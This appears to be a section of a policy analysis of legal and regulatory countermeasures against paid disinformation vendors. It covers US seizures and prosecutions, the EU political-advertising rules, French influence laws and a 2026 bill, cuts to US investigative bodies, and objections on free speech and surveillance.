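Seizing infrastructure works best when the operation depends on it. In July 2024 the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a network developed by staff of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and operated by Russia's security service. The network used AI to invent American profiles. Its operators registered accounts with email addresses on the two domains, so the seizure also cut off their supply of new accounts. X suspended the remaining accounts. The FBI and its Canadian and Dutch partners published a technical description of the network's software so that other platforms could look for it.

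This was a state operation, but the same method suits cases against vendors, who also run many campaigns on shared infrastructure. By contrast, the 32 domains seized from Doppelganger were mostly imitations of news sites, and registering a replacement costs a few dollars. That seizure was more useful as evidence, because the court papers quoted the agency's internal planning documents.

Prosecutors have had mixed results. In September 2024 they charged two RT employees with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that paid American commentators for videos. The company, which the press identified as Tenet Media, shut down within days, but the two employees were in Russia, beyond the prosecutors' reach. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the commentators said they had not known where the money came from.

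In January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Kramer had worked for a rival candidate, Dean Phillips, whose campaign said it knew nothing about the calls. Kramer said he had acted alone, to warn people about AI. He stood trial, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all the criminal charges. The Federal Communications Commission had fined him $6 million, which he said he would not pay. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its callers more strictly. Lingo was much easier to pressure than Kramer because it had a licence and a business to protect.

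In February 2025 US Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The act requires people who lobby or campaign for foreign interests to register. A marketing firm that quietly promotes a foreign government is now less likely to be criminally charged under it.

### Firms that closed, and what their people did next

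Some firms close. Cambridge Analytica shut down in May 2018 and blamed media coverage for driving away its customers. It sold data analysis and advertising more than fake accounts, but its closure shows that exposure can destroy a firm whose clients answer to voters. Some of its staff soon joined or founded other political data companies. BlackCore took down its website after Reuters asked questions. Because there is no registered company behind the name, outsiders can't tell whether the business closed or just stopped using the name.

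Closing a firm removes its name, some of its accounts and its reputation, but its people keep their skills and contacts. The loss still matters because a new firm has no record to show clients, and much of the trade depends on recommendations. Exposure may sometimes work as advertising, as the Social Design Agency's reports to its funders suggest, but only for contractors whose clients want the West to notice them.

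The Pentagon's experience suggests that a vendor can keep its client despite a poor record. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the American military had secretly used at least 300 fake accounts on X to discredit China's vaccine in the Philippines during the Covid-19 pandemic. A senior defence official acknowledged the campaign. According to Reuters, a Pentagon audit found that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had done a poor job of hiding where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract for further clandestine influence work.

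### Making clients identify themselves

Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required political advertisements to carry a label naming the sponsor and a notice stating what the sponsor paid and which election the message concerns. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy advertising about it. Regulators can fine companies up to 6% of their annual turnover.

The French municipal elections in March 2026 were an early test. The paid article promoting the fake voter guide L'Alternative 2026 looks like the kind of advertising the regulation is meant to catch. The placement service should have asked whether the article was political and who was paying for it, but the rules rely largely on what the sponsor declares, and a vendor whose business is concealment will lie. A false declaration is still a breach, and the service has to keep a record of it, which gives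 investigators a name to start from, even if the name is an intermediary's.

The law covers people who are paid to spread a political message, including influencers who take a client's money. To enforce it against hundreds of people paid in phone credit, a regulator would first have to find the payments. Fake accounts that post without payment are harder to fit into the rules.

France also has a register. *Loi no 2024-850 du 25 juillet 2024* (2024) requires people who carry out influence work for a foreign principal to declare it to the authority that oversees transparency in public life. The duty depends on who the client is, so a foreign vendor working for a French candidate would have nothing to declare. The law would therefore not have covered the French smear campaign if a local rival had paid for it.

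Countermeasures can also reach clients through public contracts, because a government can at least control its own spending. American budget laws have long forbidden agencies to use public money for unauthorised propaganda. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, applies this ban to messages that hide their government source. In 2005 it found that the Department of Education had broken the rule by paying the commentator Armstrong Williams, through the public relations agency Ketchum, to promote its school reforms without making sure his audience knew about the payment. The auditors could trace the payment through Ketchum because both contracts were public records.

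EU procurement law lets authorities exclude bidders guilty of grave professional misconduct, which could cover a firm that runs fake accounts for other clients. But the authority would need good evidence, and findings worded with phrases such as "clear links" and "probably" might not survive a challenge in court.

None of these measures restrains a government that wants to buy influence itself. Provincial governments in China do so, and an Israeli ministry allegedly bought it from STOIC, though the ministry denies this. Governments that buy influence are unlikely to write strict disclosure rules, and may enforce any they do write mainly against the opposition. Pressure on them has to come from auditors, courts, journalists or other states.

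### The French bill

On 11 June 2026, the day VIGINUM published its findings on BlackCore, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu met the political parties and promised a new law. It would include urgent court orders and heavier penalties, according to Journal du Net's *Sébastien Lecornu alerte sur des menaces lourdes d'ingérences pour la présidentielle 2027* (2026). The bill, which the government sent to the Senate on 22 July, has three articles (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères*, 2026).

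Since 2018 a French judge has been able to order a website or platform to stop the spread of false information before an election, and must rule within 48 hours. But the law covers only presidential, parliamentary and European elections and referendums, so Delogu, Piquemal and Guiraud, who were running for mayor, could not use it. The bill's second article extends the procedure to every political election. Delogu complained to the police 13 days before the first round, which would have left time for a 48-hour ruling, but the bill leaves the deadlines to a later decree.

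The first article creates a similar procedure outside election periods for falsehoods that seriously and imminently threaten national interests, such as security or the working of institutions. The government cites a December 2025 video that falsely announced a coup in France. It argues that ordinary urgent proceedings can take several weeks, which is far too long for something that spreads in a day.

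The third article raises the maximum penalty for diverting votes through false news or other fraud from one year in prison and a €15,000 fine to three years and €45,000. The maximum rises to six years if the offender meant to serve a foreign power, company or organisation. Including companies could matter for a vendor like BlackCore. If a foreign firm ran a smear campaign to impress customers, a prosecutor might argue that it was serving its own interests, without having to identify a client.

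Each article would be hard to apply in a case like the French one. The judge can act only against content that someone spread deliberately, massively and by artificial or automated means, and that could clearly distort the vote. VIGINUM found only five shares of L'Alternative 2026 on social media, so a judge might well decide that the site had too few readers to distort an election. The criminal offence requires that the fraud actually diverted votes or made people abstain. Researchers have been unable to prove such effects, and a prosecutor would probably do no better. Tripling the penalty for an offence this hard to prove is unlikely to deter a vendor in another country.

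The orders also go to hosting companies and platforms, not to the vendor or client. They can usefully limit a campaign's reach, but the vendor keeps its fee. The government plans to evaluate the extended procedure by whether judges order more removals. That figure will measure how often people use the law, but will be weak evidence of whether the market has shrunk.

*La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d'opérations » numériques d'ingérences étrangères* (David, 2026) reports that the Senate was examining the bill on 20 October 2026 and that senators thought it did not go far enough. Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez said that about a hundred foreign digital operations had targeted the 2027 presidential election since the summer. VIGINUM detected only four around the municipal elections, but the two figures may measure different things, since one campaign can include many incidents.

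### Fewer investigators in the United States

Most of these measures depend on somebody finding the operation first, and the American government has sharply reduced that work. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate, and the department shut its smaller successor in April 2025. Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, seven months after the FBI helped take down the RT network. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced plans to cut back the centre that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence.

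Universities lost people as well. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had studied covert networks from several countries, let much of its staff go in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations. Stanford said it was not dismantling the centre. Other teams are continuing this work, including the one at Clemson that measured Storm-1516.

Nobody can count the operations that went undetected as a result, but the change in who supplies the evidence is clearer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta now produce a larger share of what the public learns about influence operations, and outsiders can't check their attributions as they can check VIGINUM's. An American candidate in Piquemal's position would have fewer official bodies to turn to.

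The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data. Since October 2025, academics vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study risks to elections and public debate. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Internal data could let researchers compare people who saw a for-hire campaign with people who did not, a study that is still missing. Applicants for the data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. These conditions exclude companies such as Graphika, which do much of the detection. They are also a sensible defence against false fronts like the Burke Institute, which would have good reason to apply.

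### Objections on speech, surveillance and lawful campaigning

Critics of these laws worry that a state with the power to suppress foreign lies will soon use it against domestic opinions. Atlantico's opinion article *Délit « d'ingérence intérieure »* (2026) made this argument against a French Senate report on online information, calling "domestic interference" a vague concept and the proposals a form of opinion policing. The worry also applies to the government's bill because, despite the bill's title, its first two articles do not require the content to be foreign. This makes the bill easier to use against firms that sell influence, since a judge can act before anyone knows who the client is, but it also means that a French campaign group could be taken to court.

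The government replies that the law applies only to claims that can be objectively proven false. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that opinions, parody, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations don't count. Judges have applied this strictly. In May 2019 two Communist politicians asked a Paris court to order the removal of a tweet in which the interior minister wrongly said that demonstrators had attacked a hospital. The court refused because the tweet had some connection with real events. This safeguard does limit the law, but it also protects skilful vendors, because distorted stories about real events are the easiest to spread.

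Civil liberties groups objected to the 2024 law for a different reason. In *Proposition de loi « ingérences étrangères »* (2024), the Observatoire des Libertés et du Numérique called foreign interference a pretext for mass surveillance, because the bill allowed intelligence agencies to look for it with their "black boxes", algorithms that scan internet connection data. The public record supports part of the objection. Reporters, VIGINUM and the Citizen Lab built the published case on BlackCore from open sources, documents and a platform's records, and none of it seems to have needed bulk scanning of French internet traffic, though intelligence agencies may have evidence they can't publish. Parliament could also have passed the register of foreign influence work without the black boxes, since the register doesn't depend on them.

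Powers to label speech have caused the most trouble in the United States. The Global Engagement Center had funded the Global Disinformation Index, a British group whose list of the riskiest American news sites consisted of conservative and libertarian outlets. The State Department said its grant had paid for work abroad, but two of the outlets sued, and the dispute helped end congressional support for the centre. The best answer is to label conduct instead of content, as Meta does with its rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour. This avoids having to rule on what is true, though somebody still chooses which networks to investigate.

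Governments and vendors can also turn platform enforcement against critics. The user behind the Takaichi plan described provoking Hui Bo, a Chinese dissident, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the reports, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025. Removing accounts faster in response to complaints would make this tactic more effective, so it is safer for platforms to act on evidence of fake accounts than on the number of complaints.

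Lawful campaign firms have the most concrete complaint about countermeasures. Like disinformation vendors, they post in bulk, test messages and manage many pages for clients, so detection systems will sometimes mistake them for vendors. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for removals and hear appeals, which helps, but an appeal that succeeds after polling day does little good. The EU's advertising rules have hurt these firms more. Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political advertising in the EU rather than comply, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. A small party that used to reach voters with a few hundred euros of labelled advertising can no longer do so on the biggest platforms, while a vendor with fake accounts loses very little. The regulation's defenders can fairly reply that the companies chose to leave and that voters are entitled to know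 who is paying for political ads. But until some large platform sells political advertising under the new rules, the burden falls mostly on honest campaigns.
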